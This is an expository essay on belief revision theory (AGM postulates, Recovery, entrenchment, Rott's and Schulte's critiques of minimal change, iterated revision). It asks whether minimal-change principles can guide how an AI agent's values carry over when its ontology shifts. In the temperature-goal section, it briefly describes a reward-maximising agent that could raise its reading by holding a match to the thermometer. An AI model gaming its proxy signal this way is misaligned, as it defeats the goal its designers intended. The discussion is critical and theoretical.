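# Minimal change principles from belief revision applied to revising values

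## What happens to a value when its categories are replaced?

Belief revision is the branch of philosophy and logic that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. Most of the field starts from a principle of minimal change: the agent should accept the new information, stay consistent, and otherwise give up as little as possible. Someone who believes that every swan on a lake is white, and then sees a black one there, should drop that generalisation but has no reason to drop her beliefs about the size of the lake. The standard formal version, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after the initials of its inventors, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

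People revise their preferences too, sometimes because the terms in which they stated them no longer describe anything. A medieval physician wanted the four humours in each patient to be in balance, but modern medicine has no humours. If that physician learned modern medicine, what should the old wish become? One answer, from belief revision, is that the physician should want whatever departs least from the old wish. That sounds sensible, but it is surprisingly hard to say what it means.

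### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Here, an agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and properties it uses to model the world. An ontology shift replaces one ontology with another, so that some of the old categories split, merge, change boundaries or disappear.

An option is anything that a preference order ranks, such as a meal, a law or a whole course of history. A comparison is a single judgement that one option is better than another, written A ≻ B. A preference order collects these judgements over a set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out conditions that philosophers usually want such an order to meet. Asymmetry requires that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. Transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The usual argument for transitivity imagines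 a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and can then repeat the same trades.

Completeness, the condition that the agent can rank any two options or call them equal, is more doubtful. A person who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four. Some gaps in a ranking can be filled in exactly one correct way, which the agent would find if she thought harder or learned more. Others can be filled in several ways, with no reason yet to prefer one, and some cannot be filled at all.

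A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. If only the order of outcomes matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Decision theorists use lotteries to express how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose an agent assigns 10 to its best outcome, 6 to a middling one and 0 to its worst. The 6 means the agent is indifferent between getting the middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

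Doubling every number and adding 30 gives the outcomes utilities of 50, 42 and 30. The gamble then comes to 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42, so the agent is still indifferent. Multiplying by any positive number a and adding any constant b leaves every ranking of gambles unchanged, because the average of au + b is a times the average of u, plus b. Scale and zero point are therefore conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can compare gaps in utility, just as we can say that 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C. But saying that an outcome has "zero utility" is meaningless unless one also says which other outcomes have zero.

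A preference order is defined on a particular set of options, and a utility function is defined on a particular set of outcomes. If the set is removed, no order or function remains that could be applied to a different set.

### The temperature example

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The temperature depends on how the atoms in the region move, so the agent's utility does too. The agent can work out how good any state is as long as its model of the world contains atoms with definite motions.

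Then the agent adopts quantum physics. Its new model may describe the region without any reference to atoms, which are neither fundamental nor sharply defined in quantum theory. The agent can now describe the region in more detail and make better predictions, but it cannot say how good a state is, because the old function takes arrangements of atoms as input and the new states are not arrangements of atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and points out that the agent has to resolve it before it can make any plan to achieve its goal.

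The new states get no value, rather than a low one, and the agent can't repair this by assigning them all zero. Zero is only a point on a scale, so the new states would rank equal to any old state valued at zero. They would also rank equal to each other, which would leave the agent indifferent to everything.

Quantum physics has its own notion of temperature, which an agent could adopt. But physicists define it through energy and entropy, so it is a different quantity from average energy of motion, even though the two agree in an ordinary room. Helium cooled almost to absolute zero keeps enough motion that the classical formula would assign it a temperature several degrees higher. An agent that keeps caring about motion would therefore want different things done with the helium than an agent that cares about the quantum quantity. The original goal doesn't settle which agent is faithful to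 it, because whoever wrote it thought there was only one quantity.

Defining the goal over what the agent perceives avoids the whole problem, because new physics does not change the set of possible readings on a thermometer. De Blanc gives the example of Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that always tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel, but finds this approach unsatisfactory. The designer cared about the region and used the signal as a proxy for it. An agent whose only goal was a high reading could raise it by holding a match to the thermometer.

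The crisis can be described as ordinary incompleteness, in which the agent has ranked only some of the possible states and must now rank the rest. De Blanc suggests a version of this for further work, a single model in which only some states have utilities and the agent must generalise to the others. The description fits, but it leaves open whether there is exactly one correct way to rank the remaining states. If there is, the agent has to discover it, but if several are open to it, as the helium example suggests, the agent needs a principle for choosing among them, and minimal change is a candidate.

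### Why this is not an ordinary change of preference

Most changes of preference don't involve replacing a value's categories. In *From belief change to preference change*, Lang and van der Torre (2007) distinguish four sources of preference change: the agent learns a fact, the world changes, the agent itself changes, or the preferences change by themselves.

They find learning a fact the most natural case, and illustrate it with a plate of sushi. A diner wants to eat it, hears that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. There are four possible states (eating or not, fresh fish or old), and the diner ranks them the same way throughout. Eating fresh fish is best, eating old fish is worst, and not eating is in between, whether the fish is fresh or old. The news changes which states the diner thinks likely. Before it, eating most plausibly meant eating fresh fish, and afterwards it meant eating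 old fish, so the diner goes from preferring to eat to preferring not to.

A walker who gives up on a walk because it starts to rain is in much the same position, except that the world has changed as well as her knowledge of it. Someone who tires of one brand of mustard and comes to like another has changed without learning anything about mustard. The paper's nearest examples of preferences that change by themselves are commands from an authority and suggestions such as "let's take a trip". In these cases the input is already a preference, so it can produce the result without first changing a belief.

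The formal treatment of learning does not cover an ontology shift, even though the agent's difficulty with temperature began when it learned that quantum physics is the better theory. Lang and van der Torre represent the agent by a set of possible worlds, built from a fixed, finite stock of basic propositions, and two orderings of that set, one by plausibility and one by preference. Learning something rearranges the plausibility ordering but leaves the set of worlds and the preference ordering unchanged. An ontology shift changes the stock of propositions and therefore the set of worlds, so the old orderings no longer apply. Richard Jeffrey's probabilistic model of preference change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, has the same limit because it derives new preferences from new probabilities by holding the utility of each possible world constant.

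The other three sources fit no better. The world did not change, since matter was always quantum. The agent did not tire of its goal, as people tire of mustard, and nobody gave it a new comparison to accept.

Lang and van der Torre come closer in a passing remark. They note that whether the diner's preferences over states changed at all arguably depends on how fine-grained the language is. The ranking of states stays constant if the language has words for both eating and freshness, but reverses if it has a word only for eating. They could set this aside by choosing the richer language before the story begins, but an agent in the middle of an ontology shift cannot, because the shift is itself a move from one language to another.

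The same point counts against a well-known approach in economics. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes of taste, including addiction and fashion, are really responses to new information by people whose underlying preferences are stable. Whether or not this explains fashion, it requires underlying preferences over a fixed set of options.

### Quine's maxim

The idea that one should change as little as possible is older than the formal theory. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, compared the whole of our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to revise some of them, but logic does not determine which. A person who sees an empty lot where she expected a brick house can change her mind about the houses on Elm Street, insist that she is hallucinating, or even amend a law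 of logic. In practice she changes her mind about the houses, which Quine attributed to "our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible". This describes a habit more than it prescribes a rule, although Quine plainly thought the habit reasonable.

Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, and Bryant, in *Resolving Quine's Conflict*, both trace the phrase "maxim of minimum mutilation" to Quine's later book *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). Quine used the maxim there mainly as a caution. He held that logic is in principle as open to revision as physics, but he thought revising it would be very disruptive. On Carlson's reading, this is because we rely on the laws of logic whenever we make an inference. Rejecting a law therefore puts at risk every belief that we hold only because we used that law to infer it.

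Quine combined conservatism with other maxims for revising beliefs. His lists of these maxims vary from book to book, but Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, finds "the maximization of simplicity and the minimization of mutilation" on all of them. These two can conflict. Admitting the irrational numbers added a vast number of new objects to mathematical theory, but Quine approved because it made the rules of algebra much simpler. He conceded in 1995 that there is no known general scale for measuring either simplicity or mutilation, let alone for weighing one against the other.

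Introducing the irrational numbers was also an ontology shift of a sort, but a mild one. The rational numbers remained, with their sums and products unchanged, so anyone who cared about them could go on as before, unlike the agent with the temperature goal.

The maxim would also have to decide much more for values than it did for beliefs. Quine used it to choose among systems of belief that all fit experience. Experience had already ruled out most candidates, and the maxim was one of several considerations for choosing among the rest. The new physics does not narrow the choice of values in a comparable way, because the agent can learn from it which states are possible, but not which are good.

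### The proposal

Suppose an agent has a utility function on the states of its old ontology and then accepts a new one. It could value the new states in many coherent ways. The proposal to test is that the right way is the one that changes the old value least.

The proposal to change values as little as possible needs some background conditions to have any content. Rott observes in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the smallest possible change of belief is no change at all, and that theorists rule this out only by first requiring the agent to accept the new information and remain consistent. Similarly, the new value function must rank the new states, and must do so coherently. The proposal also depends on three things that its short statement leaves out.

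One requirement is a measure of change. It must determine which of two revisions is smaller when one reverses a single comparison that mattered enormously to the agent and the other reverses ten that hardly mattered. It must also ignore changes in the numbers that leave the value the same, such as doubling 10, 6 and 0 and adding 30 to get 50, 42 and 30.

The agent also needs an order for giving things up when it cannot keep everything. Suppose it holds that A ≻ B and B ≻ C, and then learns that A and C are the same thing under two names. It can't go on ranking that thing both above and below B. Dropping either comparison would remove the inconsistency, and both options lose exactly one comparison, so the agent has to know which one it is more reluctant to give up. Tamminga and Verhaegh, in *Katz's Revisability Paradox Dissolved*, read Quine's maxims as supplying such an order for beliefs,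 and they stress that logic alone cannot produce it.

The last requirement is something common to the old and new descriptions, and this is where the analogy with belief is weakest. Measuring how far apart two functions are requires comparing the values they assign to the same inputs, but a function on arrangements of atoms and a function on quantum states have no inputs in common. Belief revision theorists seldom face this problem because they write the old and new beliefs in a single language. De Blanc links the two models through the agent's sensors and motors, which stay fixed while the model changes, and translates the old goal by looking for the closest match between the models. For the agent with the temperature goal, the link could be the reading on a thermometer or the kinetic energy in the region, and those lead to different goals in a flask of very cold helium.

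## How does belief revision theory define the smallest change?

AGM assumes that an agent has a single language for writing down both its old beliefs and its new ones, which the agent with the temperature goal lacked. Given such a language, the theory provides a way to choose among possible changes and an order for giving beliefs up. Rott argues that this does not amount to making the smallest change, though most people in the field have thought it does. Understanding why requires a fair amount of the formal theory.

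The theory represents an agent by a belief set K, which contains every sentence the agent believes and everything that follows from those sentences. Logicians write Cn(A) for all the logical consequences of a set of sentences A, so a belief set is any set K for which K = Cn(K). Real people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as everything that an agent's beliefs commit her to, whether or not she has worked it out.

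There are three ways to change K. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p, draws the consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p and adds nothing. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to keep the result consistent. Expansion is easy to define, since K + p is just Cn(K ∪ {p}), but it is disastrous if K already contains the negation of p, written ¬p. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would end up believing every sentence in the language. The usual remedy is a definition called the Levi identity:

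K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up ¬p and then adds p, which by then is safe. Only contraction still needs a definition.

### Giving up one belief

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). If we count logically equivalent sentences as one, there are sixteen sentences about p and q, and Abe's belief set K = Cn(p, q) contains eight of them: p, q, p ∧ q ("p and q"), p ∨ q ("p or q"), p → q ("if p then q"), q → p, p ↔ q ("p if and only if q") and the tautology, which is always true.

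Suppose Abe has to give up p. He must also give up p ∧ q, which entails it, but that isn't enough. If he keeps both p ∨ q and q → p, he is still committed to p: if q is true, then q → p gives him p, and if q is false, then p ∨ q does. Nor can he keep both q and p ↔ q. There are exactly two ways for him to keep as much as possible:

- He keeps q, and with it p ∨ q and p → q.
- He keeps p ↔ q, and with it p → q and q → p.

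Either way, putting back any of the missing sentences would bring p back too. AGM theorists call a subset of K a remainder if it doesn't imply p, but adding any other sentence from K would make it imply p. Here the remainders are Cn(q) and Cn(p ↔ q).

Logic alone does not determine which remainders to choose, so the theory adds a selection function, which picks the ones the agent considers best. The contracted belief set is the intersection, or "meet", of the selected remainders. This operation is called partial meet contraction, and it was the main invention of the 1985 paper. If the function always selects a single remainder, the result is maxichoice contraction, and if it always selects all of them, the result is full meet contraction.

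Abe thinks that Ms Smith makes up her own mind, so he selects Cn(q). His friend Bob has the same beliefs but thinks that she follows her party, so he selects Cn(p ↔ q). A third observer who finds the two remainders equally good selects both and keeps only what they share, Cn(p → q).

Now the party announces that it will not support the subsidy, and all three revise by ¬p. Abe adds ¬p to Cn(q) and believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy anyway. Bob adds it to Cn(p ↔ q) and concludes that she won't. The third observer adds it to Cn(p → q). But p → q already follows from ¬p, so this observer ends up with Cn(¬p), which contains only the news and its consequences. Rott calls this kind of revision amnesic.

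Agents who start with the same belief set and learn the same thing can revise differently, so a belief set alone doesn't determine how an agent should revise it. Friedman and Halpern make this point in *Belief Revision* against the AGM notation, which makes the new belief set look like a function of the old one and the input. They consider an agent who believes p and q and then learns that they aren't both true. She should keep whichever she believed more strongly, but her belief set K can't record which one that was, because ordinary propositional logic can't express that she is surer of p than of q.

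### Recovery

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six postulates. The contracted set must contain its own consequences (Closure). It must not contain p, unless p is a logical truth (Success). It must contain nothing that was not in K (Inclusion), and if p was not in K to begin with, nothing changes (Vacuity). Logically equivalent sentences must lead to the same contraction (Extensionality). Finally, if the agent gives up p and then adds it again, she must get back everything she used to believe (Recovery):

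K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

When the agent does believe p, only Recovery limits how much else she may give up. It requires her to keep the conditional p → q for each old belief q, so that she regains q if she regains p. All three observers of the steel vote kept p → q, even the one who kept least.

Recovery is plausible for someone who forgets and then remembers that she has a dollar in her pocket. But it fails in other cases, such as this one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By Recovery, she must again believe that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for either was the novel.

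Recovery gives a worse result in another case. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. She loses her reason to think he is a criminal, so she gives up both beliefs. Later she learns that he is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, she believes again that he is a criminal, and Recovery then requires her to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

Recovery has been hard to replace. One postulate that seems weaker allows the agent to give up a sentence only if it contributes in some way to K's implying p, but for belief sets this postulate entails Recovery. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an operation called severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery but makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, severe withdrawal makes at least one of these beliefs impossible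 to give up without also giving up the other.

### Entrenchment and nearest worlds

A selection function can be quite arbitrary. It could favour Abe's view of Ms Smith in one contraction and Bob's in the next. To make the choices hang together, Gärdenfors proposed an ordering of sentences by entrenchment, which reflects how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature explains more than a report of a single fact, so an agent who has to give up one of them should normally keep the law. Gärdenfors set five conditions on the ordering:

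- It is transitive.
- If p entails q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because an agent who gives up q has to give up p too.
- A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts, because giving up either part is enough to give up the whole.
- If K is consistent, the sentences the agent doesn't believe, and only those, are at the bottom.
- Only logical truths are at the top.

Gärdenfors and Makinson then proposed that when an agent gives up p, which is not a logical truth, she keeps an old belief q exactly when p ∨ q is more entrenched than p. The test uses p ∨ q rather than q itself because the agent always keeps p → q, and q follows from p → q and p ∨ q together. She always keeps p → q because p ∨ (p → q) is a logical truth and so has the highest entrenchment. The agent therefore keeps q whenever she would still accept p ∨ q without p. Abe would still accept it, since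 he expects Ms Smith's vote with or without the party, but Bob would not.

Adam Grove's 1988 version is easier to picture. A possible world settles every question the language can express, so the steel example has four: both the party and Ms Smith support the subsidy, she alone does, the party alone does, or neither does. Grove puts the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs in the centre and arranges the rest around them by how far-fetched the agent finds them. To revise by a sentence, the agent moves to the nearest worlds where it is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. After the party's announcement, Abe's nearest world is the one where Ms Smith alone supports the subsidy, and Bob's is the one where neither does. A belief's entrenchment is the distance from the centre to the nearest world where it is false.

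Entrenchment and nearest worlds lead to exactly the same revisions. So does partial meet contraction, if the agent selects remainders by a transitive preference. All of these revisions satisfy eight postulates, and any operation that satisfies the eight comes from such an ordering:

- K ∗ p contains all its own consequences.
- K ∗ p contains p.
- K ∗ p contains nothing that K + p does not.
- If p is compatible with K, the agent adds p and gives up nothing.
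- K ∗ p is consistent, unless p is a contradiction.
- Logically equivalent inputs have the same result.
- K ∗ (p ∧ q) contains nothing that (K ∗ p) + q does not.
- If q is compatible with K ∗ p, then K ∗ (p ∧ q) contains everything in (K ∗ p) + q.

The last two postulates together require that revising by p ∧ q give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q is consistent with the result of revising by p.

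### Are these changes minimal?

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes minimal change as one of AGM's central ideas. Rott collected many earlier statements like this, including one from a chapter he wrote with Gärdenfors. He found two maxims in them. An agent should change her old beliefs as little as possible, and when she can choose which beliefs to give up, she should give up the least entrenched. He calls both dogmas because people cite them as the reason for theories that don't follow them.

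Amnesic revision is the simplest evidence that the eight postulates don't guarantee a small change, since it satisfies all of them. An agent who revises this way adds any news that is compatible with her beliefs, but when the news contradicts them, she forgets everything except the news. If she believed that the party would support the subsidy, learning that it will oppose it could make her stop believing that Paris is in France. In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher (2006) accept Rott's point and conclude that the postulates put no constraint on keeping old beliefs when the news contradicts some of them.

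Only the third and fourth postulates look like demands for a small change, and neither restricts the revision when p contradicts K. In that case K + p contains every sentence, so any revision satisfies the third postulate. The fourth applies only when p is consistent with K.

When new information is compatible with an agent's beliefs, it isn't obvious that the agent should keep them all. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) explores when the principle of keeping them all can fail. Suppose someone believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.9. She gives 0.85 to Ann's being at home with the lights on, 0.05 to her being at home with them off, and 0.10 to her being out with them off. So she believes that Ann is at home, but has no settled belief about the lights. Then she sees that the lights are off. This doesn't contradict anything she believed, but it lowers the probability that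 Ann is at home to 0.05/0.15, or one third, so she no longer believes that Ann is at home.

Amnesic revision would be less of a problem for the principle if one could show that it is a larger change than Abe's. The natural test is to compare the sentences that each revision removes from K or adds to it. One revision is clearly the larger change if it removes and adds all the sentences the other does, and more. Rott's first observation is that when the news contradicts K, this test cannot rank any two different revisions that are consistent and contain the news.

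To prove this, let φ be the news, so that K contains ¬φ, and let K′ and K″ be two different candidate revisions. One of them contains a sentence that the other lacks, so suppose ψ is in K″ but not in K′. Now consider two sentences built from φ and ψ.

- ¬φ ∨ ψ is in K, because ¬φ is. It is in K″, because ψ is. It is not in K′, since K′ contains φ, and φ together with ¬φ ∨ ψ would give ψ. So K′ has lost an old belief that K″ keeps.
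- φ ∧ ψ is in K″. It is not in K′, which lacks ψ, and it is not in K, which is consistent and contains ¬φ. So K″ has gained a new belief that K′ does not.

Each candidate changes something that the other leaves alone. In the steel example, the amnesic observer loses the belief that the party or Ms Smith will support the subsidy, while Abe keeps that belief. But Abe gains the belief that Ms Smith will support the subsidy without her party, which nobody held before. Rott notes that the result resembles those David Miller and Pavel Tichý proved in 1974 about closeness to the truth.

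One could instead count the alterations. In the steel example all three people tie at eight, since Abe and Bob each lose four sentences and gain four, while the amnesic observer loses six and gains two. If the language also has a third basic sentence on which none of them has an opinion, amnesia counts as the smaller change. Giving up p but keeping q then alters 96 of the 256 possible sentences, while forgetting q as well alters only 72. More sophisticated measures may do better, but Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, says that nobody had yet designed a satisfactory metric for the distance between theories.

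Rott's second observation concerns entrenchment. Cora, another observer of the steel vote, believes that the party won't support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it, so K = Cn(¬p, q). She finds it a little less plausible that neither will support it, less plausible again that both will, and least plausible that only the party will. Two of her beliefs are q and q → ¬p ("if Ms Smith votes for it, the party does not support it"). The most plausible world where q is false is the one where neither supports the subsidy. The most plausible world where q → ¬p is false is the one where both do, which she finds less plausible. So q is less entrenched than q → ¬p.

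Now she learns p. Her beliefs q and q → ¬p entail ¬p, so she can't keep both, and under the maxim about entrenchment she should give up q. But her nearest world where p is true is the one where both support the subsidy, so under the AGM recipe she keeps q and gives up q → ¬p.

Cora's revision is clearly sensible. She believed q → ¬p mainly because she believed ¬p. Her firmest belief about the matter was p → q, that Ms Smith would not oppose a subsidy her own party supported. Once p is true, p → q also conflicts with q → ¬p, so Cora gives up q → ¬p, the weaker of the two, and q follows from p and p → q. The entrenchment ordering still determines the result, but one can't apply it by picking out two conflicting beliefs and dropping the weaker. Rott allows that a more global version of the maxim might work. He also proves that a pair like Cora's exists whenever the agent revises without amnesia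 and the news contradicts a belief that is not among her least entrenched.

### Three ways to defend the maxims

Perhaps one should measure contractions instead of revisions. A contraction only removes sentences, so if one contracted set includes another, it is clearly closer to K, and one could use the Levi identity to extend this ranking to revisions. Rott replies that the ranking loses its meaning once the agent adds the news. A larger contracted set leads to a larger revised set, which contains more of the old beliefs but also more new ones besides the news itself. Abe came to believe something new about Ms Smith because he gave up less than the amnesic observer.

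Rott points out that Recovery, which explicitly limits what a contraction can remove, doesn't exclude amnesic revision either. To revise by φ, the agent first gives up ¬φ, and Recovery then requires her to keep the conditional "if ¬φ, then ψ" for each old belief ψ. Once she adds φ, these conditionals are trivially true because ¬φ is false, and she can infer nothing from them. Schulte (2002) goes through the derivation in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence* and credits it to Makinson. Any revision that comes from some contraction also comes from one that satisfies Recovery, so the postulate doesn't constrain revision.

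Another defence appeals to Grove's theorem, on which every revision that satisfies the postulates takes the agent to the nearest worlds where the news is true. Each revision would then be minimal by the agent's own standard. Rott replies that the postulates place no limit on how much an agent gives up when she is contradicted, so it would be strange if a theorem about them produced one. He adds that the ordering in the theorem may be only a technical device, since one could reverse it and describe the same revisions as moving to the farthest worlds. Finally, the way the constructions treat ties works against small changes, because an agent who finds several worlds equally near must allow for all of them. If she finds every world outside the centre equally near, she forgets everything whenever she is contradicted.

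These replies don't rule out that an ordering with some independent meaning, such as one based on Gärdenfors's explanatory power, would make the nearest worlds worth preferring. But the change would then count as small because of the content of the ordering, which the postulates barely constrain.

The last of these defences is that perhaps an agent should minimise only her loss of true beliefs, since there is no point in preserving false ones. Rott shows that this has an absurd consequence. If new information contradicts her beliefs, the only revisions that minimise this loss leave her with an opinion on every question, including those on which she had none before.

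He adds a stranger result. Suppose an agent replaces her false belief ¬φ with the truth, φ. Unless the revision leaves her believing every truth, she must lose some true beliefs. Take any truth ψ that she doesn't believe after the revision. Before it, she believed ¬φ ∨ ψ because she believed ¬φ, and this disjunction is true because ψ is true. She can't still believe it, because together with φ it implies ψ. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that the party will oppose the subsidy also believes that either it will or there is an even number of fish in the lake. If the number is even but she doesn't believe that it is, she loses this true belief when she corrects her error about the party. The loss hardly seems to matter, which suggests that counting sentences in a belief set is a poor way to measure what an agent loses.

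### Changing the ordering as little as possible

Another defence is to minimise change in the ordering of worlds instead of the belief set. The ordering represents an agent's dispositions to revise her beliefs, which the belief set leaves out. This avoids Rott's first observation. It also addresses a gap in AGM, which determines her new beliefs but not her new ordering, and so leaves her without instructions for the next revision.

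Craig Boutilier developed such a rule, natural revision, in the 1990s, and Rott found an equivalent one using entrenchment. When an agent learns φ, she moves the nearest φ-worlds to the centre and keeps the other worlds in their existing order. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) identifies two principles behind natural revision: agents should change their minds as little as possible, and they should believe whatever nothing contradicts.

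The trouble comes when the agent learns several things in a row. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl gave an example that Jin and Thielscher retell with some extra detail. An observer with no opinions sees a strange animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer she sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and says that it isn't a bird but some kind of mammal. She has no reason to change her mind about the colour. Yet natural revision requires her to:

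| After learning | Nearest worlds | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four, tied | | |
| "it is a bird" | red bird, other bird | red non-bird, other non-bird | |
| "it is red" | red bird | other bird | red non-bird, other non-bird |
| "it is not a bird" | red non-bird, other non-bird | red bird | other bird |

When she learned that the animal was red, she changed the ranking of only the worlds where it is a red bird. The worlds where it is a red non-bird stayed tied with those where it is a non-bird of another colour. When she has to accept that the animal is not a bird, both kinds of world are therefore equally near, and she no longer has any view about its colour.

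The same rule can also make an agent hold on to old beliefs for too long. In Rott's example, an agent believes that Barney is either French or Flemish, then learns that he isn't French, and then that he isn't Flemish. Worlds where Barney is neither started out further away than the others, and the first revision didn't bring them nearer. So the agent moves to the nearest world where he isn't Flemish and concludes that he is French, which she had just learned was false. Rott's third observation generalises these cases. Revisions that contradict old beliefs and change the ordering as little as possible treat recent information incoherently. The agent accepts each new piece of information without question but entrenches it so weakly that she gives it up first when she next learns something that contradicts her beliefs.

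Later authors have mostly responded by adding conditions. Darwiche and Pearl had already proposed four postulates for repeated revision. In terms of worlds, an agent who learns φ must preserve the order among the φ-worlds and the order among the ¬φ-worlds, and must never lower a φ-world relative to a ¬φ-world. These conditions rule out amnesic revision. Someone who believes q, learns p and then learns ¬p should have the same beliefs as if she had learned ¬p straight away, but an amnesic agent may have lost q in the process.

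Natural revision, however, satisfies all four postulates. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2011) show that it is the most conservative operation that does. They exclude it by requiring that the agent not completely ignore what she learned just before the latest news. They call the most conservative remaining operation restrained revision. When an agent who follows it learns φ, she makes the changes natural revision requires and also breaks ties in favour of worlds where φ is true. So the observer who sees that the animal is red puts red non-birds ahead of other non-birds, and she still believes that it is red after the expert's verdict. Jin and Thielscher reach a similar position with a postulate of independence. They reason that someone who sees a red bird also learns that the animal would be red even if it were not a bird.

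Under restrained revision, we still conclude that Barney is French, because the world where he is French was strictly nearer than the one where he is neither, so there was no tie to break. Lexicographic revision, the opposite policy, moves every world where the new information is true ahead of every world where it is false. We then conclude that Barney is neither French nor Flemish, but Booth and Meyer show that this policy is the least conservative of the operations they allow. So we can ask for the smallest change to an ordering only after deciding how much weight the latest information deserves, which the principle of minimal change doesn't settle.

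Rott concludes that minimal change does not explain what AGM and its successors do, and he thinks several kinds of coherence explain it better. He says he is not arguing for or against conservatism as a norm.

### Losses against additions

Oliver Schulte approaches the question through decision theory. He separates two kinds of change that Rott's comparison combines, retracting old beliefs and adding new ones, and points out that an agent can often reduce one only by increasing the other. In his example, a cognitive scientist believes that if SOAR, an AI system, isn't intelligent, then no machine is, because she thinks SOAR is the only candidate. She has no view on whether any machine is intelligent. When she learns that SOAR isn't, she has to either add the belief that no machine is intelligent or retract her conditional.

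Economists have a standard principle for such trade-offs, named after Vilfredo Pareto. One should reject an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Schulte therefore calls a revision Pareto-minimal if no other revision that accepts the news retracts less without adding more, or adds less without retracting more. He proves that a revision of K by p is Pareto-minimal exactly when it meets three conditions:

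- The result contains p.
- It contains nothing that K + p does not.
- If K already contained p, nothing changes.

This definition of a smallest change is precise and hard to object to, but it rules out very little. When p contradicts K, every belief set meets the second condition and the third doesn't apply, so every belief set that contains p counts as a minimal change. Schulte notes that this part of his theorem is the same as Rott's first observation. When p is compatible with K but not in it, any belief set between Cn(p) and K + p counts as a minimal change, so the scientist can keep her conditional or drop it. AGM is stricter in this case because it requires her to keep all her beliefs.

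Schulte objects that AGM uses two standards for judging changes. When new information is compatible with the agent's beliefs, AGM ranks avoiding losses above avoiding additions, but when it contradicts those beliefs, AGM permits any Pareto-minimal trade-off between the two. He thinks there should be a principled reason for the difference.

He shows with an example that putting losses first in both cases doesn't work. An agent believes that the first two of three objects are on a table and has no opinion about the third. Her belief about the first object also commits her to two empty conditionals, "if the first is not on the table, the third is" and "if the first is not on the table, the third is not". Now she learns that the first is not on the table. She can't keep both conditionals, but she has to keep one to minimize her losses. Whichever she keeps, she ends up with a firm belief about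 the third object just from learning about the first.

These empty conditionals are in K only because K is closed under consequence, and Schulte gets a better result by dropping closure. A belief base is a set of sentences that the agent believes directly rather than by inference. If only changes to the base count, the agent never has to add anything except p, so the conflict between losses and additions disappears. The smallest consistent change is to remove just enough basic beliefs to make the rest consistent with p, and then add p. An agent whose only basic belief is that the first object is on the table replaces it with its negation and acquires no view about the third object.

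Recovery fails for belief bases too, which is an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads, and who wants to consider how it would have landed if tossed. She gives up the belief that it was tossed, then restores it. Under Recovery, she also regains the belief that it landed heads. With a belief base, she must also give up the belief in heads when she gives up the belief in the toss, and she doesn't regain it when she restores the toss. This leaves the question open, as it should be.

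For belief bases, minimal change does rule out some revisions, usually including amnesia. Which revisions it rules out depends on which beliefs are basic. Abe and Bob both believe p, q and p ↔ q, but Abe's basic beliefs are p and q, while Bob's are p and p ↔ q. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, each makes the smallest possible change by dropping p and adding ¬p. Abe still believes q but Bob now believes ¬q, so they disagree about Ms Smith.

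## Can the same rules revise preferences over a fixed set of options?

Minimal change is easier to define for preferences than for beliefs if the set of options stays fixed. With a belief base, the smallest revision depends on which beliefs we treat as basic. In a preference order, the natural basic items are the comparisons between pairs of options, so we can measure a revision by counting the comparisons it changes. However, several revisions often tie for the smallest, and an agent can rarely act on all of them.

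### Revising to the nearest order

Sven Ove Hansson published a model of this kind in 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), he distinguished four changes: an agent can acquire a comparison, give one up, start to consider a new option, or stop considering an old one. Hansson called the first two revision and contraction, as in AGM. The other two change the set of options and raise separate problems.

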